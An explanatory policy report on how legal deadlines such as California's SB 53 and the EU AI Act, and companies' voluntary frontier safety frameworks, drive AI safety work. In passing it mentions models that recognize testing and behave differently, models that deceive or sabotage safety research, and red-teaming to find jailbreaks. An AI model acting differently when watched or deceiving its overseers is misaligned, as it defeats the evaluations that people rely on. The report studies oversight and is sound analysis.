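# Legal Deadlines and Company Commitments as Drivers of AI Safety Work

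## Two sources of pressure and how to tell whether safety work lasts

Companies that build advanced AI systems put some of their effort into safety work, which means finding out whether a system could cause serious harm and making that harm less likely. They do some of this work because of legal deadlines (dates when a law begins to require something of them) and some because of internal commitments (safety promises that they set and can change themselves). Both can act as forcing functions, which are targets that make an organization do work it would otherwise put off.

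By late 2026 both legal deadlines and company commitments had changed, making it possible to ask what happens to safety work when they do. The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, sets requirements for high-risk AI, known as high-risk duties. These were to start on 2 August 2026 for uses such as hiring and credit, and a year later for AI built into products such as medical devices. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, covers the proposal to postpone both dates, which became law on 27 July 2026, six days before the first. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) gathered the public versions of twelve AI developers' safety policies and found that seven developers had issued more than one. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had published its ninth version by July 2026.

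### What safety work consists of

The most visible part is testing whether a model, the trained system underneath a product such as a chatbot, could help someone carry out a cyberattack or build a biological weapon. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) ranks such tests by cost. The most expensive, which nobody could actually run, would have novices try to build and release a weapon with the model's help. Next are laboratory tasks that use a harmless stand-in. The cheapest are written questions about chemistry and biology, which made up most of the tests in use at the time. A model that fails easy questions is unlikely to be a good adviser to a weapon builder, but passing them is much weaker evidence that a model would be.

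Safeguards against misuse include training a model to refuse harmful requests and filtering its inputs and outputs. Companies also have to protect the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, because anyone who has a copy can train the refusals away. Alignment research aims to make models behave as their developers intend even when nobody is checking. Companies also monitor how customers use their models and, increasingly, how they use the models themselves. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) describes automated review of internal use after the fact, as well as sandboxes, which isolate a model from other systems. Risk reports are also safety work. This one presents an argument about misaligned models, those that pursue aims their developers did not intend, in eight numbered claims and lists ways the argument could fail.

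The people who do this work include security engineers, trust-and-safety staff, researchers who study what goes on inside models, and red teams, which attack a system to find its weaknesses. Some work outside the company. Government institutes in Britain and the United States run tests, and Anthropic has paid members of the public for reporting ways around its safeguards.

### Frameworks and if-then commitments

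A frontier safety framework is a company's published policy on how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks from its most capable models. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and the first framework appeared that September. METR's survey, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), reports that sixteen companies agreed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish frameworks. Twelve companies had done so by December 2025.

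Most frameworks center on the if-then commitment, a promise that if a model reaches a stated capability, stated safeguards will be in place. The Carnegie Endowment primer uses the example of a chatbot that could coach a novice through making a chemical or biological weapon. The company first defines a tripwire, which is the point at which the model can advise a malicious person well enough to give that person a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. It then promises that if a model reaches the tripwire, determined users will reliably fail to get such advice from it and terrorists will be very unlikely to obtain its weights. A company that cannot ensure both should neither release the model nor even store it until it can.

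That last condition also makes the example a pause commitment, a promise to stop training or delay release if the required safeguards are not ready. In practice, a company that sees warning signs would have to slow down before its model reaches the tripwire, or it will end up with a model that its own policy forbids it to keep. Tests need a margin that allows for this, so some frameworks call for safeguards when a model comes near the tripwire, without waiting for proof that it has crossed it.

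The commitment creates pressure because the company has to plan to meet it. A company that expects such a model in two years has that long to build the restrictions and the security, and can hire accordingly. The commitment is also politically attractive because people who expect the capability soon and people who doubt it will ever come can both accept it. The doubters expect it to require little beyond the tests.

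Real frameworks are looser than the example. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds capability thresholds in nine of the twelve, conditions for halting deployment in nine, and conditions for halting development in eight. The frameworks of Cohere, Naver and NVIDIA have no capability thresholds. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) found that most companies use phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" even for steps as large as pausing development, and that the documents often don't make clear who has the final say.

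### How dates slip and how thresholds slip

A law usually starts to apply on a set date, regardless of what models can do by then, while a company's framework usually starts to apply when a model reaches a specified capability. This difference affects how each can weaken.

A legislature has to act to move a legal deadline, and it does so in public. The Digital Omnibus took eight months to get from proposal to law, with published drafts, consultations and open lobbying on both sides. A capability threshold can recede with much less notice, for example when a company redefines it. Google DeepMind's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research once included a number, a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of progress. Zhu found that a later version refers only to "historical rates", although the company's announcement described the capability levels as "sharpened". In June 2026 xAI, Elon Musk's AI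 company, replaced a numerical limit on its models' dishonesty on the MASK test with a general criterion of acceptable risk. Removing the number makes it much harder for outsiders to show that a model has crossed a threshold, though it doesn't necessarily make the threshold laxer.

A company can also leave the threshold unchanged but decline to declare that a model has reached it. Someone has to make that judgment from test results that are often ambiguous. In the best-documented cases of doubt so far, developers chose caution. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records that several developers applied stronger safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that new models had crossed a threshold. The evidence for a more recent case is weaker. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a short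 Swedish item, relays a Financial Times report that Anthropic has activated part of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. An AI wrote the item from the newspaper's headline and opening lines, so it is a poor guide to what changed inside the company.

Capabilities can also turn up earlier than anyone planned for, which a date in a statute cannot do.

The two kinds of trigger overlap. Companies also set themselves dates. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) lists a red-teaming goal with a target of 1 January 2027, which the company completed on 6 October 2026. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports another, for a policy on how fast AI development should go. Laws have also started to rely on companies' thresholds. Since 1 January 2026, SB 53, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has required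 large developers to publish a framework and comply with it.

### Decoupling

Deadlines and thresholds are written commitments, and what organizations do often drifts away from what they have written. Sociologists call this decoupling. In the classic account, *Institutionalized Organizations*, Meyer and Rowan (1977) distinguish an organization's formal structure (its departments, programs, goals and policies) from its daily work. They argue that much of the formal structure exists because society expects it, and that having it brings legitimacy and resources whether or not it works. But following it to the letter would often interfere with the work, and close inspection would expose the mismatch. Organizations therefore loosen the link between structure and work by leaving the work to professionals, keeping goals vague and not examining results closely. Hospitals, in one of their examples,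 treat patients and try to ignore information on cure rates.

Meyer and Rowan did not regard decoupling as fraud. Staff in such organizations often act in good faith and sort things out informally, and Meyer and Rowan thought this might even be the most reasonable way to get good work done under rules that do not fit. They expected decoupling most where outsiders find the output hard to appraise, such as in research and development units. An AI safety team's output is also hard to appraise, because when the team succeeds, the harm it worked to prevent does not happen.

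Their account hardly covers the case of a company that does exactly what its policy requires but achieves nothing by it. Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, therefore distinguished the gap between policy and practice from a gap between means and ends, in which an organization carries out its policy but the policy does not achieve its purpose. They argued that this second gap had become more common and more consequential, because demands for accountability push organizations to do what their policies say. Where the link between activity and result is hard to see, they expected internal structures to grow ever more complicated, reform to become continual, and resources to drift away from the core goal.

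In AI, a company could have a perfect compliance record, running every test in its framework on time, and still learn little. This could happen because models increasingly recognize when they are being tested and may then behave differently, a problem that Bengio and colleagues describe. Research on corporate social responsibility has run into the same difficulty, and *How Companies Restrain Means–Ends Decoupling* (2024) argues that researchers have to move from studying whether companies carry out an activity to studying how it affects the environment and society.

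### Four levels at which work can survive

Safety work can last or lapse at four levels: the written promise, the people and budget behind it, the practice (tests run, safeguards switched on), and the effect on risk. Evidence about one level does not show whether the work has lasted at another.

Written promises are the easiest to check, which is probably why so much research stops there. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria and found a median score of 18%, but they caution that documented commitments may not reflect what companies do. A company with a thin document may still have solid safeguards. A revised promise may even be better than the original. In June 2026, Anthropic revised its threshold for automated AI research in a separate document written for regulators, saying it wanted to match the underlying threat more closely. Outsiders can compare the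 two texts, but they need some view of the threat to judge that reason.

Staffing and budgets are harder to see from outside than a company's written commitments, and may not match them. A company may drop a promise after hiring the team and building the system, and the work may continue because the staff and tools are already there. It may also keep the promise but shrink the team.

Companies now publish a good deal about their practices, but they write most of it themselves. Bengio and colleagues note that there are no standardized external audits, and they list how well companies keep voluntary commitments as a gap in the evidence. Even a well-reported change in practice can be hard to interpret. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported on 30 November 2026 that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so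 that safety and security measures could keep up. The news came from *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), an essay by the company's chief executive that sets out principles for legislation and describes voluntary steps Anthropic has taken. The pause is a real change in practice, but it doesn't by itself show whether a written commitment required it or how much risk it removes.

The effect on risk is the hardest level to measure, and the red-teaming goal shows how close a company can get. Anthropic had promised an internal method for finding jailbreaks, tricks that get a model past its safeguards, in the filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons. The method was supposed to do at least as well as all the participants combined in Anthropic's bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding jailbreaks. The company built an automated system and compared it with bounties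 it had run on its biological-weapons filters between 20 April and 11 September 2026. By its own assessment, Anthropic kept the promise and the practice exists. Whether fewer people can now get help with a weapon depends on how well the company fixes the weaknesses it finds, and on attackers who never enter a bounty.

The table puts the main laws and frameworks in order. The framework dates follow Zhu.

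| Date | Event | Source of pressure |
|---|---|---|
| 19 September 2023 | Anthropic publishes the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy | Company |
| 18 December 2023 | OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, publishes a trial version of its Preparedness Framework | Company |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind publishes its Frontier Safety Framework; sixteen companies agree in Seoul to publish frameworks | Company |
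| 1 August 2024 | The AI Act enters into force | Law |
| February 2025 | Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft, NVIDIA and xAI publish their first frameworks, xAI's as a draft | Company |
| 15 April 2025 | OpenAI issues version 2 | Company |
| July 2025 | The EU publishes a Code of Practice for its general-purpose model duties, the AI Act's requirements for developers of broadly capable models | Law |
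| 22 September 2025 | Google DeepMind issues version 3.0 | Company |
| 19 November 2025 | The European Commission proposes the Digital Omnibus | Law |
| 19 December 2025 | Anthropic issues a compliance document, a framework written to meet legal duties and separate from its voluntary policy | Both |
| 1 January 2026 | SB 53 takes effect in California | Law |
| 24 February 2026 | Anthropic issues version 3.0 | Company |
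| April 2026 | Meta issues version 2 and Google DeepMind version 3.1 | Company |
| 27 July 2026 | The Digital Omnibus enters into force and postpones the high-risk duties | Law |
| 30 November 2026 | Anthropic announces a pause in the general release of new advanced models | Company |

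## How a legal deadline creates safety work

When a law takes effect on a fixed date, a company has to plan backward from that date. Lawyers list the duties, someone becomes responsible for them, and staff compare them with what the company already does. Managers then fund whatever is missing, and the company publishes a document. The funding step is the most likely to produce a safeguard. The other steps mostly produce documents, though these can matter later if a regulator or a court holds the company to them.

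### From the duty to the document

SB 53 left developers about three months between the governor's signature and 1 January 2026, and law firms began advising them at once. Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025), a client alert from that October, offered steps to take before the law took effect. ZwillGen told large developers that they would have to compile their policies into a single framework, and that misleading statements could now bring civil liability. In July 2026, National Law Review's *California’s SB 53* (2026) was still advising companies to start by checking whether the law covers them. The risk of liability for a careless promise also affects what a company is willing to write down.

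METR (2025) released a template that companies can use to draft their frameworks, with example language and blanks to fill in. It draws mainly on the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice. METR doesn't believe that the template "reduces risks to acceptable levels", and a company could probably complete much of it without changing any of its tests.

Naming an owner also achieves little until that person has staff and some power over releases. OpenAI's compliance document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, makes one subsidiary, OpenAI OpCo LLC, responsible for complying with the California law and another, OpenAI Ireland Limited, responsible for the EU Code. The Irish subsidiary's directors oversee the risks. The heads of safety systems, preparedness and information security can propose changes to the framework, but the legal department runs the process. xAI (2025) wrote that it designates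 "risk owners" who have to mitigate the risks assigned to them. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades AI companies on safety, found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI. The institute is an advocacy group and xAI did not answer its survey, so a team could exist that the reviewers never saw, but designating risk owners doesn't show that one does.

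The largest developers seem to have found few surprises when they compared the duties with their existing practice. When Anthropic endorsed the bill, it argued that the requirements would formalize what many developers already did. When it announced its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, it wrote that much of the framework reflected "an evolution of practices we've followed for years". Which bills passed partly explains this overlap. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state bills by the Washington think tank CSIS, found that the most demanding proposals failed and the ones that mirrored industry practice became law. A deadline for doing what a company already does creates little new work, and its main value is that it makes stopping harder.

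The legal duties differed from the voluntary policies in scope. OpenAI's voluntary Preparedness Framework counts harm as severe only if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Its compliance document, in line with SB 53, includes risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. Signatories of the EU Code must always consider four risks, including harmful manipulation, which is the use of models to distort people's behavior, for example in election interference. Anthropic and OpenAI both include this risk in their compliance documents but not in the risk categories of their voluntary policies. As Williams and Freund pointed out in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic also removed radiological and nuclear risks from its voluntary policy in February 2026, though its compliance document still covers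 them.

It is much harder to establish whether companies then paid to close these gaps. OpenAI's document contains no budget or headcount. The company writes that it is "still in the early stages" of developing an approach to manipulation, and that monitoring a model after release may work better than testing it beforehand. The document gives three tiers of capability, with examples, for each of the other risks, but for manipulation it has only a paragraph that OpenAI expects to change. The duty's visible results so far are this short section and some exploratory research. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, Anthropic's document places some internal uses of models under separate evaluation processes that are "in development", so Anthropic acknowledges the gap and is apparently working on it.

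Incident reporting is more likely to have created operational work. SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state. OpenAI describes a response plan under which staff sort incoming reports, investigate, contain the incident and decide whether the law requires them to notify anyone. A company can't do that with a document alone, because someone has to be available when a report arrives. It is unclear how much of this existed before the law.

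A published framework is weak evidence of safety. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) criticizes SB 53 for securing only "disclosure of intent", when catastrophic risk calls for demonstrated capabilities and verified compliance. Two thresholds in xAI's December 2025 framework show how much safety can depend on the work behind the published text. xAI will deploy a model only if it answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and it backs that limit with filters that watch conversations for specific steps in making a weapon. It also requires a dishonesty rate below 1 in 2 on MASK, a test of whether a model lies under pressure, so a model that lied in 49% of cases would pass.

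### What companies published, and when

Anthropic published its compliance document on 19 December 2025, 13 days before SB 53 took effect. It was the first major developer to do so, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). xAI followed on 30 December, two days before the law took effect. Its framework opens in nearly the same words as the voluntary one that xAI (2025) issued in August, but adds "catastrophic risks" and a statement that the framework complies with the California law.

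OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta already had frameworks when January 2026 began. In November 2025, Future of Life Institute (2025) listed OpenAI's as the second version of its Preparedness Framework, from April 2025. The best evidence that OpenAI also used this framework for SB 53 comes from a dispute in February 2026. OpenAI had released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, and for the first time treated a model as having "High" cybersecurity capability under the Preparedness Framework.

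The Midas Project, a watchdog group, then accused the company of breaking the law. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the group argued the framework required further safeguards at that level, to protect against a model that deceives people or sabotages safety research. OpenAI replied that those safeguards applied only if the model could also operate independently for long periods, and that its tests suggested the model could not. It conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" but said it was confident that it had complied. In Nolan's account, the two sides disagreed about what the Preparedness Framework meant, but neither disputed that compliance should be judged against it.

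OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May 2026, almost five months after SB 53 took effect. The document became OpenAI's official framework under that law and also served as the public summary of the framework that the EU Code requires. In the announcement, OpenAI (2026) called its Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach and said the new document applies the relevant parts of it to specific legal obligations.

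Google DeepMind issued version 3.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* in September 2025 and replaced it with version 3.1 on 17 April 2026. Meta replaced its Frontier AI Framework with an Advanced AI Scaling Framework on 7 April 2026.

| Company | Framework in place on 1 January 2026 | Next new document | Separate compliance document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Frontier Compliance Framework (19 December 2025) | Responsible Scaling Policy 3.0 (24 February 2026) | Yes |
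| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework 2 (15 April 2025) | Frontier Governance Framework (28 May 2026) | Since May 2026 |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework 3.0 (22 September 2025) | Version 3.1 (17 April 2026) | No |
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework 1.1 (14 July 2025) | Advanced AI Scaling Framework 2 (7 April 2026) | No |
| xAI | Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework (30 December 2025) | Updated version (30 June 2026) | No |

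The California date therefore prompted two of the five companies to publish something new. All five issued new or revised documents between April and June 2026, including three revisions of Anthropic's voluntary policy. Shortly afterward, on 2 August, the European Commission was due to gain the power to enforce the EU's duties for general-purpose models. OpenAI wrote its document partly for the EU Code, and xAI (2026) added the Code's terminology to its framework. The link is weaker for Meta, which declined to sign the Code and, as METR explains, has to show compliance by other means. New models and ordinary yearly revisions could also explain some of the timing.

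Some of the updates that came before the EU date made substantive changes. Google DeepMind's version 3.1 raised the security standard for models that could be misused, adding background checks for people with sensitive access, teams that look for insider threats, and round-the-clock incident response. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a post by a researcher at GovAI, an AI governance research group, counts this as a real improvement. It also criticizes the new governance section for not identifying who can block a deployment. xAI's June update added the legal terminology but also removed the numerical limit on dishonesty, as Zhu recorded. The Future of Life Institute concluded that companies had published fuller frameworks as the deadlines approached, but that the frameworks had "weak teeth".

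### Why some companies keep two documents

Anthropic and OpenAI both explain the arrangement partly by definitions. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), "catastrophic risk" means harm on the scale of an existential threat or the destabilization of global systems, far above SB 53's threshold of 50 deaths or injuries. Anthropic also wants the policy to focus on its most central measures, so it uses other documents for legal requirements that go further or differ. OpenAI uses the Preparedness Framework partly to advance the science of managing severe risks, and doesn't want it tied to the computing-power thresholds that determine which models a law covers.

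Neither company gives liability as a reason, but it probably is one. A developer that violates its own framework under SB 53 can be fined up to $1 million per violation, and Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation remains legally unclear. This gives companies good reason to put only what they are sure they can do in the enforceable document and to keep their ambitions elsewhere. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, critics used loose wording from an OpenAI policy written before the law existed to accuse the company of breaking that law. Less than four months later, OpenAI had a separate document that it said was designed to meet "baseline legal requirements", though it has not linked the two events.

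The arrangement limits which commitments a law can protect. Anthropic argued in December 2025 that SB 53 would keep developers from quietly abandoning their commitments as models became more capable or competition grew. But its pause commitment was in its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy, and it dropped that commitment two months later. It voluntarily disclosed the change and explained its reasons at length.

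The two kinds of document are hard to separate in practice. OpenAI's compliance document refers readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework for details of how it governs deployment, so it is unclear how much of that appendix is now part of its legal commitments. Anthropic's voluntary policy requires regular risk reports, and Williams and Freund observe that their contents look broadly consistent with what companies are expected to report under SB 53 and the EU Code. The same analysis by the same staff can therefore serve both purposes. This is efficient, but outsiders can't tell whether the law or the policy produced the work, or which of them would have to end for the work to stop.

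Google DeepMind has managed with one document so far. The GovAI post tentatively supports this approach and argues that Anthropic and OpenAI did not need to separate theirs. The advantage of a single document is that critics can hold a company to everything in it, but the company's lawyers may want to remove material for the same reason.

### Dated promises without a law

Governments have also used public deadlines without legal force. In Seoul in May 2024, companies agreed to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. The deadline required little new writing from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Naver and OpenAI, which already had frameworks. OpenAI's progress report for the summit, OpenAI (2025), cited the trial version of the Preparedness Framework from December 2023.

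The deadline did prompt other companies to publish frameworks. Meta's is dated 3 February 2025 in *Meta Frontier AI Framework (Version 1.1)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI policies. Amazon, Cohere, G42 and Microsoft published theirs the same month. xAI released a draft and promised a revised version within three months, but took six, publishing the finished framework on 20 August.

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts four companies that joined the Seoul commitments after the summit. Two of them, Magic and NVIDIA, are among the twelve companies with published frameworks, so ten of the original sixteen had published one by December 2025. The other six were IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu, now called Z.ai. Mistral and Z.ai still had no framework when the Future of Life Institute finished collecting evidence in June 2026,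 sixteen months after the deadline. Both received poor grades and some criticism, but no penalty.

Even so, the Seoul deadline led more companies to publish a first framework than SB 53 did. This isn't a fair comparison of voluntary and legal deadlines, because most large developers had already published something by the time SB 53 came. It does suggest that a public deadline can be enough to produce a document, at least from companies that care about their standing with governments. But some of the documents had little in them, such as the frameworks from Cohere and NVIDIA, which had no thresholds.

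The White House Accord, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026, calls for six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026 (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, 2026). A team and an auditor's contract are harder to produce from a template than a framework, but a company could still rename an existing team, or hire an auditor and show it very little. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so companies will be choosing auditors before the standards are settled.

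### What studies of deadlines add

Two studies from outside AI offer evidence on whether imposed deadlines improve work. Ariely and Wertenbroch (2002), in *Procrastination, Deadlines, and Performance*, compared two sections of an executive course at MIT, with 99 students in total, who each had to write three short papers. One section had evenly spaced deadlines. In the other, students chose their own deadlines at the start of the course, could not change them afterward, and lost 1% of the grade for each day they were late. Most chose early dates even though they gained nothing by doing so, apparently to make themselves work. The section with imposed deadlines still earned better grades, averaging about 89 compared with 86.

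Since these were existing class sections, the students may have differed in other ways. A second experiment, in which 60 students proofread three texts for pay, had similar results. Students with imposed weekly deadlines found the most errors, followed by students who chose their own dates, and then those with a single deadline at the end of three weeks.

The experiments give some support to legal deadlines over internal commitments, and the case may be stronger than they suggest, because companies can revise their own dates and the students could not. But the imposed deadlines that worked best were also evenly spaced. SB 53's duty to publish a framework had a single deadline, which is closer to the arrangement that worked worst in the proofreading experiment, and both companies that wrote something new for it finished in the last two weeks. Recurring duties look more like the weekly deadlines.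 OpenAI, for example, has committed to reassess its compliance document at least once a year and to decide every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need updating. The comparison with students is limited, though, because students who put off an essay are fighting their own habits, while a company that puts off safety work has usually chosen to spend the money on something else.

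Deadlines can also damage the decisions they speed up. Since the 1990s the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has had target dates for completing its reviews of new drugs. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that approvals bunched in the weeks just before these dates. Among drugs submitted from 1993 onward, those approved in the last two months before a deadline had 5.5 times the odds of later being withdrawn for safety reasons, compared with drugs approved at other times. They also had 4.4 times the odds of later receiving a black-box warning, the agency's most serious kind.

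Withdrawals are rare, so the first estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.3 to 27.8. FDA staff disputed some of the data in a letter to the journal. The study is also observational, so drugs that reached the deadline undecided may have been harder cases. The bunching itself is plausible evidence that reviewers changed their behavior to meet the deadline.

SB 53 required AI companies to publish a framework by 1 January. A hurried framework might be vague or copied from an older one, but nobody had to declare a model safe by that date. The drug study therefore applies less directly to this deadline than to a safety team that has to finish its tests before a planned release. It would also apply to a law that gave evaluators a fixed number of days to object to a new model, since they could then have to choose, as the FDA does, between deciding late and deciding on incomplete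 evidence.

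## What happened when AI law deadlines moved

Companies plan backward from a legal deadline only if their managers believe it will hold. The AI Act's high-risk duties had fixed start dates for more than a year. Then, for eight months, companies had to prepare for those dates while EU lawmakers openly tried to change them. The Digital Omnibus could have shown how such uncertainty affects compliance work, but no independent survey seems to have measured that work before and after. That leaves a handful of surveys made for other purposes, the advice lawyers gave their clients, and simple arithmetic about when waiting is worthwhile.

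### What the Omnibus changed

Under the Commission's proposal of 19 November 2025, Niestadt explains, the duties for listed uses such as hiring would have started six months after the Commission confirmed that technical standards or other compliance tools were ready. For AI built into regulated products, companies would have had 12 months. If the tools were not ready in time, the duties would have started anyway on 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively. CADE's *EU's Digital Omnibus proposes major delay to AI Act high-risk rules*, an early account of the proposal, warned that companies faced "a moving target", since the Commission could make the duties apply sooner. The Council and the Parliament's committees preferred fixed dates, and those two dates became the actual start dates.

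The final law postponed the duties for listed uses by 16 months and those for products by a year. It left most of the Act's other dates unchanged, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains.

| Rules | Original date | Date after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk duties, listed uses (hiring, credit, education and others) | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
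| High-risk duties, AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Marking of AI-generated content, systems already on sale | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Marking of AI-generated content, new systems | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| General-purpose model duties | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's power to enforce the general-purpose model duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |

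The postponement permanently exempts some products. The AI Act already had a grace period for high-risk systems on the market before the duties begin. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Omnibus's formal title, clarifies that once a provider has lawfully sold one unit, it can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements, as long as it does not significantly change the design. A company that launches a hiring tool in October 2027 can therefore sell it for years without the certification that the original date would have required. The law firm Cooley predicted in *EU AI Act*, its note on the proposal, that this would encourage companies to launch products earlier. The exemption also gives companies a reason to leave an old design unchanged, even where a redesign would make the system safer. Systems intended for public authorities must comply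 by August 2030 regardless.

The Omnibus also narrowed the duties. Software that only assists users or improves performance is now less likely to count as a "safety component", one of the main grounds for classifying a system as high-risk. Some companies that put off their compliance work may no longer need to do it.

### The case for delay and the case against

The official reason for the delay was that the technical standards and national authorities needed to apply the law were not ready. Companies were supposed to show compliance mainly by following the standards, which translate broad requirements such as accuracy and human oversight into engineering specifications. Many governments had also failed to set up the authorities that would supervise companies. 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, notes that only eight member states had told the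 Commission about their national contact points by March 2026, seven months after the deadline. According to the regulation, keeping the August date would have raised costs too much to be justified.

Industry groups had made the same point. DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus* (2026) argued that companies could not realistically comply without standards, guidance and functioning authorities. The German digital industry association Bitkom, in its *Position Paper on the Digital Omnibus Package* (2026), asked lawmakers to pass the new dates quickly in a separate "Stop-the-Clock" measure. European telecom companies wanted a longer delay, until a year after the standards were in place. But according to Niestadt, smaller companies that answered the Commission's call for evidence asked for guidance and support tools more than for changes to the law.

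The Commission estimated that the new timeline would save businesses between €68 million and €204 million. It did no separate impact assessment, saying the amendments were "technical in nature". There is apparently no official estimate of the harm to people whom a faulty system turns down for a job or a loan during the delay.

Consumer and campaign groups, including BEUC and Corporate Europe Observatory, objected to the delay, as did many of the citizens and non-governmental organizations that answered the call for evidence. Other independent observers were more sympathetic, including Daniel Schnurr of the Centre on Regulation in Europe, a think tank, who considered the extension reasonable.

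The missing standards were a real obstacle, and critics of the delay have no very good answer to what a company should have certified its product against. But the delay doesn't guarantee that the standards will be ready. Deloitte warned that, given the slow progress so far, they might still not be finished by December 2027, and that it was unclear what would happen then. The Commission can write its own specifications as a fallback. The Omnibus also sets deadlines for the Commission to issue guidance, but the guidance on monitoring systems after sale isn't due until 2 September 2027. A company that waits for it will have only three months to act on it before the first high-risk duties begin.

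### What companies did

Lawyers quickly changed their advice. Five days after the Commission published its proposal, Cooley was telling clients to plan for delayed dates, while also preparing for an early start and keeping good records. When the Omnibus became law, White & Case told companies to update their compliance roadmaps but cautioned that the extension "does not materially reduce the work required". This advice is decent evidence that companies rescheduled work, but it doesn't show how many stopped working on compliance.

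The survey closest to the event comes from Ethisphere, which sells services to corporate ethics and compliance departments. It questioned 134 mostly large organizations in June and July 2026. EU lawmakers had already agreed on the delay, but it was not yet law for most of that time. The survey covered the compliance departments' own use of AI. While 85% had a written AI policy, only 32% monitored or audited the use of AI tools and 15% required staff to document AI-assisted work. Just 11% felt "very prepared" to answer questions about their AI use from a regulator, an auditor or their board.

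These figures show a large gap between policy and practice, but they cannot show whether the delay widened it, because Ethisphere did not ask the same questions before November 2025. Only 2% named regulatory uncertainty as an obstacle to responsible adoption of AI. Ethisphere emphasizes this result and takes it to mean that compliance departments are not waiting for the EU to settle its rules, but a department could be adopting AI while postponing its preparations for the AI Act. Ethisphere also has a commercial interest in telling companies to start preparing now.

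Before the delay, IAPP's *AI Governance Profession Report 2025* (2025) found that 77% of organizations were working on AI governance. The result is not fully independent, because the IAPP represents privacy professionals and produced the report with Credo AI, which sells AI governance software. Two questions from a spring 2024 IAPP survey, which the report partly drew on, would make a better baseline. The IAPP asked more than 670 people in 45 countries and territories whether they were confident of complying with the AI Act and whether their AI governance budget was adequate. Outsiders would learn more from asking similar organizations these questions in 2027 than from anything published so far.

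Privacy teams, which often take on AI governance, were already shrinking before the Commission proposed the Omnibus. In September 2025, two months before the proposal, ISACA, an association for technology audit and security professionals, surveyed more than 1,800 privacy professionals. The median privacy team had shrunk from eight people to five in a year, and half of the respondents expected further budget cuts, according to IDM's *Budget Cuts Hit Privacy Teams Hard*. If AI governance teams turn out to have shrunk in 2026 as well, the delay will be only one of several possible causes.

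Sharma argues in *The EU AI Act deadline moved, vendor questionnaires will not* that the legal date matters less than it seems, because large customers send their software suppliers questionnaires about AI risks and will keep doing so whatever the EU decides. Sharma is a consultant and offers no data, but the mechanism is plausible. A supplier that needs evidence about its AI risks to win a contract this year gains little if the regulator is willing to wait until the end of next year.

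### The duties that kept their dates

The Omnibus postponed duties that fall mostly on companies that make or use AI for particular purposes. It did not postpone the general-purpose model duties, which cover the largest developers. This is the main limit on what the Omnibus can show about AI safety work. Even a perfect survey of high-risk compliance would provide little direct evidence about whether OpenAI or Anthropic would test its models less if its own deadline moved.

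The Commission's power to enforce those duties took effect on 2 August 2026, as planned. Its AI Office can now demand documents, evaluate models and order corrective measures. Fines can reach 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The unit that evaluates models had only 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

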